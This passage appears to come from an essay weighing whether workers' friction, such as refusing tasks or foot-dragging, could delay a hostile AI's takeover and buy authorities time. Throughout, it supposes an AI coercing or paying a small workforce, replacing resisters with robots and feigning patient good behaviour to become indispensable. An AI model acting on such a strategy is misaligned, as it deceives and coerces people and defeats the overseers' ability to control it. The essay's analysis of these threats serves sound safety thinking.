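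The earpieces would also let people work to rule, by doing exactly what the voice told them and nothing else. A foreman can't easily rewrite his instructions during a shift, but an AI watching through the worker's camera might correct its own in seconds. The tactic would therefore work best where the AI couldn't detect the problem, such as when a bearing feels too hot or a drill makes an odd sound that a poor microphone doesn't pick up.

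People can have great leverage even if machines do most of the work. Lee expects robots to take over 95 to 99 percent of many jobs, while somebody carries parts to them, unloads the truck or repairs the robots when they break. If nobody else can do these remaining tasks, refusing to do them stops the rest of the work. These jobs would also be scattered. A mine in Chile needs a person at that mine, so Lee doubts that a few thousand people in one place could sustain an AI civilisation.

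Cotra thinks the number of workers an AI needs could become small, which would change the danger. If it needed only thousands or hundreds of people, it might find enough willing ones or coerce others. Each remaining worker would be harder to do without, but a few hundred people are much easier to pay, watch or threaten than tens of millions. Workers might therefore lose their combined leverage well before the AI could manage without any of them.

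Workers' leverage could also shrink before the robots arrived. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and workers will stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. If young people don't train as chip technicians because the job seems to have no future, there will be fewer technicians who could refuse to work. The few who remained might be very hard to replace at first, but that would give the company an even stronger reason to finish automating their work.

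Resistance itself could also lead the AI to replace its workers. On the imaginary estate where workers kept their jobs only while they were worth more than a machine, holding back too much made the machine the better choice. That risk would not deter people if the AI was already building robots as fast as it could, since they would lose their jobs whether they resisted or not. They would then have good reason to resist early, while the AI still needed them.

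AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* argues that no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work. If so, AI will need human workers for some time after it becomes very capable. Friction will then matter for longer, but an AI will also have longer to find cooperative workers and learn what they know.

### What five months could buy

The delay in the twenty-step project, from 20 months to 25, changes the outcome only if the authorities need between 20 and 25 months to notice the danger and prevent it. If they need 12 months, they succeed without the delay, and if they need 36, they fail even with it. If their response were equally likely to take any length of time up to 60 months, foot-dragging would make the difference in 5 cases out of 60, or about 8 percent.

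That could be a valuable 8 percent if the alternative was a permanent loss of control. Other people might also achieve much more in five months than they could today. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky outlines how things might go well, including a period when AI is roughly as capable as people but not far beyond them. He thinks a few months of its labour could amount to "millions of person-years", some of which could go into making later systems safer. Rob Wiblin, summarising an interview with Cotra, writes that all the leading AI companies have essentially this plan for superintelligence, which is to shift much of their AI labour from building more powerful systems to protecting against them.

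This could fail in several ways. Wiblin's summary also includes the worry that government agencies can't interpret the evidence fast enough, or reach enough shared understanding of it to sound an alarm. The AIs doing the protective research might be untrustworthy. And if the hostile AI was following Karnofsky's strategy of patient good behaviour, a delay might give it more time to make itself indispensable.

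The people trying to stop the AI would face friction too. They would need chips, electricity and repairs from the same industries, and technicians who didn't know which project was dangerous might slow both equally. If the response would have taken 22 months but also took 25 percent longer, it would finish after 27.5 months, two and a half months after the AI. Foot-dragging would help only if it slowed the AI more than it slowed everyone else, and for that, workers would have to know whose project they were working on.
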